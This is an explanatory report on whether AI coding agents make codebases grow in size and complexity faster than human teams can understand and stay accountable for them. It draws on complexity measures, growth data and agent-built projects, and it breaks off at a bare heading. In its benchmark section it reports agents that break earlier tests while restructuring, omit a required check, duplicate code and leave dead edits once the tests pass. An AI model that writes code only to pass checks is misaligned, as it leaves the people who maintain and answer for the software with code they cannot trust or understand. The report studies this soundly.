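# Whether AI-generated code makes codebases grow complex faster than human teams can stay accountable for them

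## The argument and the terms it uses

AI coding tools write and change software on request. The early ones, a few years ago, finished a line that a programmer had begun. Current ones carry out whole tasks, and a small team using them can produce in months an amount of code that once took years. Someone then has to keep the software running, change it when needs change and answer for it when it does harm, and so far that work has depended on people who knew how the software worked. Some software engineers and researchers argue that AI makes software grow in size and complexity faster than people can come to understand it, so that a team sooner reaches the point where it can no longer answer for what it runs.

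Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. AI raises the rate at which teams add code to their software.
2. The complexity of the software rises at least as fast as its size.
3. Human understanding does not speed up to match.
4. People can be accountable for software only if they understand it or have an adequate substitute for understanding it.

The conclusion is that the period in which a team can answer for its software gets shorter.

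Accountability here means that a named person or body can explain the software, has the power to change it, and bears the consequences if it fails. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a similar definition for public institutions, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition used here adds the power to change the software because explaining a fault does not repair it.

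The conclusion concerns time because the backlog of code that nobody understands grows at the rate changes arrive minus the rate the team can absorb them. If a team can absorb 100 changes a month and receives 110, it falls behind by 10 a month. If AI doubles the inflow to 220 and the team absorbs no more than before, it falls behind by 120 a month, twelve times as fast. In *Time to Wall*, a programmer writing as hundredmondays calls the moment when people no longer understand a codebase the Wall, and expects quicker iterations to bring it sooner. But the same programmer avoided the Wall indefinitely by consistently correcting the structure of the AI's code by hand, so how much sooner it comes may depend a good deal on how a team works.

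Different findings would weaken different premises. The premise about growth would be weaker if teams using AI added little more code than before, or soon deleted most of what they added. The premise about complexity would be weaker if complexity per line held steady or fell as agents worked on a codebase, perhaps because they also tidied it. Understanding might keep pace with the code if engineers who can question an AI could learn a system several times faster than engineers reading alone. The premise about accountability is harder to test because it is partly a claim about what the word "accountability" requires, and because it allows for substitutes for understanding. If tests, AI reviewers or audits were adequate substitutes and grew along with the code, the premise would still be true but the conclusion would no longer follow. The argument therefore also assumes, without quite stating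 it, that the substitutes are inadequate or don't keep up with the code.

### How a change reaches a codebase

A codebase is all the source code (the text that programmers write) of a software system, with its tests and configuration. Tests are small programs that run parts of the software and check the results. Codebases are large. The mid-sized software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had about 4 million lines of code in 2024, which would fill some 67,000 printed pages at 60 lines a page.

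In most teams, programmers work on a separate copy of the shared codebase rather than editing it directly. After making a change, a programmer runs the tests and submits the differences as a pull request, which is a proposal to alter the codebase. In code review, someone else examines the proposal and asks questions, requests corrections or approves it. After approval, the team merges the change into the shared codebase and later releases it to users. If the change causes trouble, the team can revert it.

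A coding agent is an AI system that takes over the author's role. It reads the codebase, edits files, runs the program and repeats these steps until the task is done. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* traces the shift to 2025, when GitHub, the main platform for hosting code, introduced an agent that accepts an assigned task and returns a pull request. This changes who has worked through the code by the time it merges. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) points out that a human author who struggles with a problem comes away with at least a partial understanding of the solution, even when the resulting code is messy. The reviewer then forms their own understanding. When an agent is the author, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code, and if they only skim it, the code can merge without anyone having read it closely.

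Maintenance is the later work of repairing faults, adding features, adapting the software to new environments, and refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Brooks observed in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that all successful software gets changed, because users who like it find uses its designers never planned for, and because it outlives the machines it was first written for. A team therefore needs to understand its code long after merging it, often after the people who approved it have left.

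### Complexity

The most common measure of code complexity is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. The score starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each yes-or-no decision. For example, a function (a named piece of code that does one job) might adjust the price of a delivery by adding a surcharge if the parcel is heavy, adding a customs fee if the address is abroad, and taking off a discount if the customer is a member. Those three if-statements give the function a score of 4.

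In *Structured Testing*, Watson and McCabe (1996) calculate the score from a diagram of the code in which boxes stand for steps and arrows for the possible moves between them. The score is the number of arrows minus the number of boxes, plus two. The delivery function has nine arrows and seven boxes (three decisions, three price adjustments and the end), so its score is again 4. There are eight possible routes through the function, but four are enough to generate the others mathematically: the route on which every answer is no, and the three on which exactly one answer is yes. Watson and McCabe therefore recommend four tests. They treat 10 as the standard limit for one function, and report that some organisations have successfully used limits as high as 15.

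Their examples also show that a long function can be less complex than a short one. One function of 282 lines scores 1 because it contains no decisions, while another of 30 lines scores 28. The premise linking complexity to size is therefore an empirical claim, and a codebase could in principle double in length while its individual functions stayed simple.

A system made of simple functions can still be hard to understand, however. The cyclomatic score measures one function at a time, not whether a change in one place breaks something in another. Computer scientist John Ousterhout defines complexity more broadly, as the extent to which a system's structure makes it hard to understand or change. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling* applies this definition to AI coding. It covers small changes that require edits in many places, and cases where a developer cannot tell which parts a change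 might affect. No single number captures all of this, so studies of complexity rely on partial measures.

Brooks made the classic argument that a program's complexity grows faster than its size. He reasoned that a larger program usually has more kinds of parts, not just more copies of the same ones, and that because these parts interact, the complexity of the whole "increases much more than linearly". Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. That is a worst case, since programmers have long divided systems into modules so that most parts cannot affect one another. Brooks reasoned from the nature of software and gave no measurements for this point, so the premise is plausible but not settled.

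The same essay distinguished essential from accidental complexity, and the distinction now appears throughout the debate about AI. Essential complexity comes from the problem, including what the system must do, what data it holds, and how its rules fit together. Accidental complexity comes from the tools used to build the system, such as awkward programming languages or slow machines. Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, which they achieved by removing accidental complexity. He also argued that such gains are limited by the share of effort that accidental work takes. If that share is half, eliminating it only doubles output, and a tenfold gain would require a share of at least nine-tenths.

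The Next Web calls AI assistants the most effective attack on accidental complexity yet, but argues that understanding a system and changing it safely have not become easier. This seems right about the typing, but the line between accidental and essential complexity has blurred. Gradient Institute describes agents that interpret requirements and check edge cases, which Brooks would have counted as essential work. Agents can also create accidental complexity, for example by copying a block of code where a programmer would have written one shared function. The difference matters for the conclusion because accidental complexity can be removed, while complexity that comes from the features themselves stays as long as the features do. If most of what agents add is clumsy structure, a later clean-up could recover some of the lost time.

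### Technical debt and what it leaves out

The term technical debt also predates AI-generated code. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison to debt in a 1992 report on WyCash, a system for managing financial portfolios. In a passage that Cutter's *Ward Cunningham* reproduces, he wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds development if programmers pay it back promptly with a rewrite, but every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest.

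In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says his team kept learning more about the financial objects in its program. The debt was the gap between what the programmers had come to understand and what the code still expressed. He did not mean the metaphor as permission to write bad code now and fix it later, though many programmers took it that way. A team that only adds features, and never reorganises the program to reflect what it has learned, eventually spends all its effort on interest and makes no progress. *Managing Technical Debt*, in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that the term has since widened to cover future work created by almost any shortcut or poor design in the code itself.

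Cunningham's debt metaphor describes code that has fallen behind its team's understanding, whereas the worry about AI is that code will grow faster than the team can understand it. To cover this second case, Storey adds cognitive debt, the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to work on it, and intent debt, for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, argues that lost understanding usually builds up through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the tests passed, without the deliberate choice to borrow that the word "debt" suggests. Storey allows that a team may sometimes make the trade knowingly, as a start-up might when it needs quick feedback on an idea.

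### Who presses the argument and who doubts it

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, says that code review used to teach a team its own system, and that this breaks down once a junior engineer can generate code faster than a senior one can review it. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, warns that a team's shared understanding may erode faster than the team rebuilds it. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Flask web framework, argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that machines cannot bear responsibility, so people must be able to understand what machines produce. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make a version of the argument aimed at AI laboratories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to follow.

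The doubters dispute different parts of the argument. Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, says that nobody ever fully understood the largest codebases, and that he has taken over abandoned ones and relearned how they work. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, says that reading code "was always a proxy" for knowing whether software works, and now relies on specifications, automated checks and trying the product. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, goes further and sets a rule at the security company StrongDM that humans must not write or review code. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, is fairly comfortable shipping large volumes of agent-written code because agents also make much more thorough testing practical.

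Storey concedes Goedecke's main fact. In her account, no one person has to understand a whole system, provided that the team together understands enough of it to change it safely. How much is enough remains in dispute, as does whether a team can recover understanding once it has lost it. Goedecke's own experience is evidence that recovery is possible, though an abandoned codebase is easier to learn than one that agents alter every day, because it doesn't change while someone is learning it.

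### Two claims that are easily confused with it

The argument does not depend on AI writing buggy code, though bugs would make the problem worse. Storey accepts that AI-written code may work and may even be well designed, and an earlier post by Storey (2026) suggests that cognitive debt tends not to show up as failing builds or subtle bugs. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as AI use spread, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, yet the rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat. Those rates count only faults that someone noticed, so they do not prove that the code was sound, but they do show that people can pay less attention to code without any visible rise in failures. A team in that position might see nothing wrong until it needed to make a difficult change.

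The other claim is that AI does not make programmers more productive. This is closer to an objection, because if AI added little code there would be little extra to understand. The best-known evidence for it is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early that year. Later results look different. At the company He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after management made doubling them a target, although the researchers warn that AI's exact contribution is uncertain and that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) relays a similar view from a retreat of software practitioners, whose first headline finding was that verification has replaced code generation as the bottleneck. People who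 press the argument generally take the gains in output for granted, since they see those gains as the source of the problem. But doubling the number of pull requests does not by itself mean the codebase grows twice as fast, because changes vary in size and some remove code.

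## How fast codebases grow with AI

Codebases grew for decades before AI wrote any code, so any effect of AI would have to show up as faster growth than before. Evidence about the earlier rate comes from systems that people extended for years and from cost models fitted to finished projects.

### Growth before AI

Around 1970 Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady, both at IBM, began studying successive releases of the company's OS/360 operating system. Over the next 25 years Lehman drew up eight "laws" of software evolution, which are generalisations from release histories and have exceptions. They apply to software for real-world jobs that keep changing, such as running a payroll. The law of continuing growth is that such software must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. The law of increasing complexity is that each round of changes makes the software more complex unless someone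 works to prevent it.

In his law of conservation of familiarity, Lehman held that the people who develop and use a system must keep their mastery of it, and that adding too much at once weakens this mastery, so the amount added per release tends to stay level. When people wrote all the code, the ones extending a system also had to understand it, and their confusion slowed them down. A coding agent can keep adding features after its users have lost track of the system, so this limit on growth may be weaker now.

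The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is the best-studied long-lived codebase. *Evolution in Open Source Software* (Godfrey and Tu, 2000) measured 96 versions and found that the kernel's growth was speeding up, although earlier work had suggested it would slow down. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) examined more than 800 versions released over 14 years. Total complexity rose with size, but the average cyclomatic complexity of a function fell, largely because developers kept adding small functions. So a codebase can grow for a long time without its average function becoming more complex.

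The Linux kernel had about 176,000 lines at version 1.0 in 1994 and about 40 million by early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. That is an average of 19% a year, but percentage growth has slowed. The last doubling took about a decade, or 7% a year. Thousands of contributors now add roughly two million lines a year to the kernel, which is one of the largest shared projects in the world.

For the effort behind a given amount of code, the classic reference is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects. Its basic version has two formulas:

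- effort = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05 person-months
- duration = 2.5 × effort^0.38 months

KLOC stands for thousands of lines of delivered code, and a person-month is one person's work for a month. Because the exponent on size is slightly above 1, doubling the size multiplies the effort by about 2.07. For a million lines, the effort is 2.4 × 1,000^1.05, or about 3,390 person-months, which is more than 280 years of one person's work. The second formula then gives a duration of about 55 months, which implies a team of about 60 people. Each person would produce about 295 finished lines a month, a low figure because the effort also covers design and testing.

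COCOMO is based on projects from the 1960s and 1970s, before modern languages and free libraries, and Boehm reported that the basic version came within a factor of two of the true effort only 60% of the time. The coefficients used here also describe small teams on familiar work, and a million lines is far beyond that scale. Boehm's coefficients for software under tight hardware and regulatory constraints put the same million lines at about 14,300 person-months. The model is still useful for rough estimates, because an error of several times in either direction matters little when the gap is a hundredfold.

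### Codebases that agents built

In early 2026, three companies published accounts of projects that used coding agents to write software. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which agents wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that assigned agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a web browser at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

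Two later projects went further. The developers of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had agents rewrite much of it in the programming language Rust. *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI produced a million lines of code in 11 days at a cost of $165,000. The largest case is the Craft suite, a set of free programs modelled on Photoshop, Word, Excel and other commercial products. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, measured its first 12 days of public development.

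The last column below applies the basic COCOMO formulas to the same number of lines.

| Codebase | Lines | Time | People and agents | Reported cost | COCOMO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI internal product | About 1 million | 5 months | 3 engineers, later 7 | None published | 55 months, about 60 people |
| Anthropic C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | 1 researcher, 16 agents | Just under $20,000 | 22 months, 14 people |
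| Cursor browser | Over 1 million | About a week | Hundreds of agents | None published | 55 months, about 60 people |
| Bun rewrite | About 1 million | 11 days, then months of fixes | 1 lead developer, many agents | About $165,000 | 55 months, about 60 people |
| Craft suite | 2.6 million in 12 programs | 12 days | Small core team, many outside contributors | None published | 30 months, 23 people for each program |

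Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI team needed about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. COCOMO gives a similar ratio, estimating 55 months for a project the team finished in 5. The saving in effort looks far larger, since seven engineers working for five months is 35 person-months, about a hundredth of COCOMO's 3,390. Part of that gap is probably because the million lines include documentation and internal tools, whereas Boehm counted only delivered code and left out comments. The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they set agents to do it continuously.

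In the two projects with published costs, code cost about 16 cents a line for Bun and 20 cents for the compiler. At COCOMO's rate of 295 lines per person-month and an illustrative $10,000 per person-month, it would cost about $34 a line. The agents' figures leave out the salaries of the people directing them, but even so, the cost of writing code no longer limits the size of a codebase much.

Outsiders have examined some of these projects more closely than others. OpenAI's product is internal, and a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, is based on the company's write-up rather than an inspection of the code. The compiler's code is public and received the closest review. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison relays a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to a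 "competent textbook implementation". Carlini himself considers the code reasonable but well short of an expert's. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Toward the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations but did not fully succeed.

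Ayende takes a harsher view in *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*. He considers many of the compiler's faults architectural, and thinks that bringing it to production standard would take about as much work as writing a compiler directly. He gives no estimate to support this, and newer models have overtaken the February 2026 model the project used. But if he is even partly right, a first version's line count is a poor guide to how much work remains.

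The outside evidence about the browser concerns what it displayed on screen. Willison, quoted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), found that it rendered the Google home page mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon floating beside one of them. Lin says new agents can still understand the codebase and make progress in it, which is encouraging for further growth but doesn't show whether a person could do the same.

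Bun's rewrite is the strongest case because it shipped to millions of developers. A single merge added 1,009,257 lines, and agents spent months fixing bugs and running tests before the code was released in Bun 1.4. Paul Dix, the founder of the database company InfluxDB, thought that stabilising the code for release was more of an achievement than translating it, and that there was too much code for people to read.

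The Craft suite added more code in 12 days than the Linux kernel now gains in a year, though much less of it was finished. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits (saved sets of changes), at least 61% of them crediting an AI as co-author, and nearly 31,000 test functions. The programs were a median of 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps. Popular AI (2026) tried the suite for its *ArtCraft review*, and its verdict for most professionals was "not yet", partly because some features looked finished until the testers went beyond a simple demonstration. ArtCraft, the suite's maker, labels all thirteen programs on its *Crafting Apps* page as either early alpha or in development.

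The programs kept growing after the launch. Sobania and Briesch followed thirteen of them until mid-November (Rupture Brief Tech, *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over*, 2026). The seven oldest averaged about half a million lines each and the six newer ones about 200,000, for a total of about 4.7 million after six weeks. Between 30% and 40% of commits and pull requests were bug fixes. The oldest programs had also attracted about 300 contributors each, a number that popular projects from before AI took about three years to reach. Hundreds of contributors could spread understanding of the code more widely, but few of them can have known it for more than a few weeks.

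Most of these projects had an unusual advantage because someone had already worked out what the software should do. Carlini's agents could check their compiler against existing test suites and against GCC. Willison calls such suites "the cheat code" for building a browser. Bun's developers could compare their work with the earlier version, and the Craft programs copy commercial ones. OpenAI's internal product had no existing software to copy and took the longest, although its team also started with older agents. The company has since built new software faster. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks, again with no human-written code. Copying therefore can't fully explain these speeds, but they are still closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary team should expect.

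### Growth in ordinary organisations

Most programmers work on existing software with far smaller AI budgets. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with data on agents running to December 2025. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not. They took the second developer's record from exactly a year earlier, because people who show no public sign of using AI may be using it privately. They then compared how each pair's output changed over about 30 weeks.

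Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended took it to 180%. The effect was much larger for raw code and much smaller for finished software:

| Weekly output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 17.3 times as many |
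| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The seventeenfold increase in the first row doesn't measure growth in codebase size, because it counts deleted lines as well as added ones. It also averages each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Agents working alongside developers raised commits least among the most active quarter, by 62%, compared with 217% among the least active quarter. Since busy developers write most of the code, total output must have risen by less than the averages suggest. But the effect among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply once a stronger model arrived in late 2025, so the figures may understate the effect of current agents.

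People who adopt a new tool may commit more code simply because they are entering a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to a paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a packaging tool, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Busy periods therefore don't explain most of the AI effect.

The drop from code to releases may occur because each stage of the work, such as review or testing, needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, and any value below 1 means the two inputs mostly have to grow together. A team that receives far more code but has no extra hours for the later stages will therefore release only slightly more. They expect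 the gap to narrow if AI takes over those stages, but this could make it harder for a team to stay accountable, since people get to know the code by doing that work.

Use of new software rose even less than releases did. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Lower quality or people's limited time to discover new apps could explain this, but the researchers could not tell which. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, also reports no matching rise in downloads and concludes that companies should make teams smaller. That might reduce coordination work, but it would leave each remaining person with more code to understand.

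Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Malo and colleagues report that code uploads across GitHub were 80% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, whereas they had previously grown by an average of 15% a year.

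Few studies measure the net size of an established codebase, which is the most relevant measure here. He and colleagues report that the codebase at the company with the "2×" mandate grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. That is roughly a quarter a year, well above the Linux kernel's recent 7%, but some of the growth predates heavy use of AI, and a commercial company adding products might have grown quickly anyway. On this evidence, AI makes teams add code faster. The rate can rise a hundredfold for a codebase that agents build from scratch, but for an established one the increase is probably much closer to a doubling.

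Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%.

These shares measure how much of the new code AI writes, not how fast output grows. If people kept writing as much as before, a 90% AI share would mean ten times the old output. Pull requests per engineer at that company only about doubled, which implies that people now write about a fifth as many by hand as they used to. AI's work therefore partly replaced human writing and partly added to it. The replacement also matters for accountability, because even a codebase that grows no faster than before becomes less familiar to its team if people write fewer of the changes themselves.

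### What lines of code measure

Programmers have long distrusted lines of code as a measure of productivity, because two programs can do the same job at very different lengths, and deleting redundant lines improves software while reducing the count. Ayende gives the extreme example of OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI agent to messaging and email services and has about half a million lines. NanoClaw serves a similar purpose with about 500 lines, because it has a model add the connections each user wants.

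Length is a better guide to how much there is to read. Someone who wants to know what a codebase does has to read the useless lines as well as the useful ones, and often can't tell them apart in advance. For example, Carlini found that agents often reimplemented functions the codebase already had, and assigned an agent to merge the copies. A second copy adds nothing for the user, but a maintainer has to read it, check whether the two versions differ, and work out whether a fix to one belongs in the other.

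Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of code to read has grown much faster than the value delivered. If lines changed rose by a factor of 17.3 and releases by a factor of 1.3, each release now has about thirteen times as many changed lines behind it. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two figures come from partly different groups of developers and because agents write wordier code than people do, though wordy code still takes time to read.

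Line count is a limited measure even of how hard a codebase is to read. A thousand lines of repetitive settings take less effort than fifty lines of dense arithmetic, and a maintainer rarely needs to read the whole codebase at once. Counts also depend on whether they include tests and documentation, which can make the rest easier to understand. They can also miss code that is still in use. NanoClaw is short partly because each user's copy generates its own additions. Ayende points out that a security flaw in those additions can't be fixed in one place.

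In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Rick Brewster says he has worked for over 20 years on Paint.NET, his image editor for Windows, which had about 700,000 lines of code. Claude then wrote another 180,000 lines so that the program could run on Linux. That much code would have taken Brewster about five years at his average pace. He values the result and says it would never have happened without the AI. He caught some bad design decisions and faulty memory handling, but says that he "cannot possibly review 180,000 lines of code". He used to know the program line by line, but he has not thoroughly read the new code, which makes up about a fifth of it.

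## How code changes when AI agents keep extending it

A codebase can grow a great deal and stay manageable if new code goes in sensible places, as when Linux developers kept adding small functions. Coding agents often add each new case to whatever function handled the last one. The trouble appears when an agent has to extend code it wrote earlier. Most tests of coding ability can't detect this because they give an agent only one task.

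### How complexity builds up

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs over several rounds. One of the programs searches source code. Its first version only has to find exact phrases and character patterns in Python files. Later versions must also handle JavaScript and C++, match code by its grammatical structure, apply automatic fixes, and finally cover Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rewrite much of it later, while one that starts with a general way to add languages can mostly build on what it has.

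At the start of each round, the agent sees the existing files and the new requirements but has no memory of the earlier conversation. Unless the files explain why something is there, the agent has to guess. It can also overlook existing code. Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark, describes a task about manufacturing in a video game. Agents write a calculation in the first round and are explicitly told to reuse it in the fifth, but they often try to rewrite it from scratch and get it wrong.

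The easiest place to put a new case is usually a function that already handles similar ones. By the last round of the search task, one agent's matching function had 117 lines and contained most of the program's decision points. Each addition was small and reasonable by itself. Reorganising the function would have taken more work and could have broken working features. In a blog post about two models from early 2026, Orlanski gives an example of such breakage in a backup program. GPT-5.3 Codex reorganised its code around a stricter definition of a backup job, which broke 28 tests of earlier features and left 18 of 68 tests passing. Claude Opus 4.6 left the old behaviour alone and passed 53, but never added the check the new requirements called for.

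Agents copy code for much the same reason. In a program that simulates circuits, Opus 4.6 wrote the same sorting algorithm four times. The fourth was a general helper function, which the agent used in nine other places but never used to replace the first three. GPT-5.3 Codex sometimes created a good shared structure and then bypassed it. Its first version of the search program sent every match through one common path, but two rounds later it built a separate path for the new kind of match instead of extending the common one. Agents also leave behind edits from abandoned attempts. *TRIM* (2026) describes a method for finding such edits, which it defines as changes that can be removed entirely while the tests still pass.

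Ordinary tests check what a program does, so they don't catch any of this. A program with four copies of a sorting function passes as easily as a program with one. An agent that only has to pass tests therefore has little reason to spend effort on structure.

### How SlopCodeBench measures it

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and its own last version of the program. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent cannot see the tests, and every checkpoint after the first repeats the tests from earlier ones. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, all writing Python, with a prompt that asked for little more than a program that met the specification.

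They measured the structure of the code in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions which are already highly complex. To calculate it, they gave each function a "mass" that combines its cyclomatic complexity with its length:

- mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

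The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and two 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25. Erosion is 200 ÷ 250, or 0.8.

If a programmer split the large function into four pieces, each with a complexity of about 6, erosion would fall from 0.8 to zero even though the program still made the same decisions. A low score therefore means that the complexity is divided into small pieces, which are usually easier to read and test one at a time, but the program may be just as complex overall.

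The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns the researchers considered wasteful, such as naming a value that the program uses only once.

### What happened over successive checkpoints

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Some of this increase was inevitable because the programs gained features. But erosion is a share, so it would not have risen if agents had distributed new complexity the same way as the old.

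The rise in verbosity came mostly from copying. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. Individual lines looked about as good at the end as at the beginning, so a reviewer who saw only the latest change might not have noticed anything wrong.

One of the clearest cases is main(), the function where a program starts, in a resource manager that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. Over eight checkpoints, its complexity rose from 13 to 92 and its length from 38 lines to 240, so its mass grew about 18-fold. The first version read the user's command-line options with a standard library. The last version used hand-written code with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for each way of typing it, and no shared helper. By Watson and McCabe's rule of one test per independent path, this function alone would need 92 tests.

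No model passed every test for any complete problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, fully passed 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because later checkpoints repeat earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled during a problem, even though agents changed a much smaller share of the code in later rounds. Some of that cost comes from reading a bigger program.

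### The comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The human repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion grew five times as fast from one sample to the next in the agents' code, and it rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human repositories.

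The fivefold figure is the weakest of these because the steps are not the same size. A checkpoint adds a batch of features to a young program, whereas a small fix or a year of work might separate two sampled commits from a human project. The difference in levels doesn't have that problem, but it compares established projects with small command-line tools and web services that agents built from nothing. In a small program, one long function that interprets the user's commands can dominate the score. The researchers did not have people solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions, which would have been the fairest control.

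Still, polish and popularity don't seem to explain the gap. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub had an average erosion score of 0.33, slightly better than the 0.37 of major projects with at least 10,000. The verbosity comparison needs more care, since duplication is sometimes a reasonable design. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451 for verbosity, above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

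### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models, though in late November 2026 it did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
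| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The record has risen only from 29 to 32 checkpoints fully passed, out of 196. Erosion has not improved consistently. At medium effort, the newest models have erosion scores of about 0.70, well above GPT 5.5's score at high effort. More reasoning seems to help, since Opus 5.5's score drops from 0.70 to 0.50 at the higher setting, but that setting costs four times as much. GPT 5.4 has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.28, but the figures for that run match those for a special prompt asking for clean code. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they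 can't show whether newer models' code erodes more slowly from one checkpoint to the next.

The verbosity column is less reliable for comparing generations. Snorkel AI gives the same formula as the paper, and its scores for the paper's models match the published ones. However, it now lists 341 wasteful patterns instead of 137, and GPT 5.5's score on its leaderboard has risen from 0.269 in June to 0.319. Another column is supposed to give the share of lines that match those patterns, but it shows 0.890 for GPT 5.5, which can't be right if verbosity, which includes the same lines, is only 0.319. Orlanski's scoring tool, *scb-check*, also counts a category of "structural rules" that the paper's formula leaves out. GPT 6 Astra's score of 0.16 therefore isn't firm evidence that it writes less verbose code than its predecessors, though it may well do so. The erosion scores barely changed between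 June and November, so they are safer to compare.

### Whether instructions or feedback can stop it

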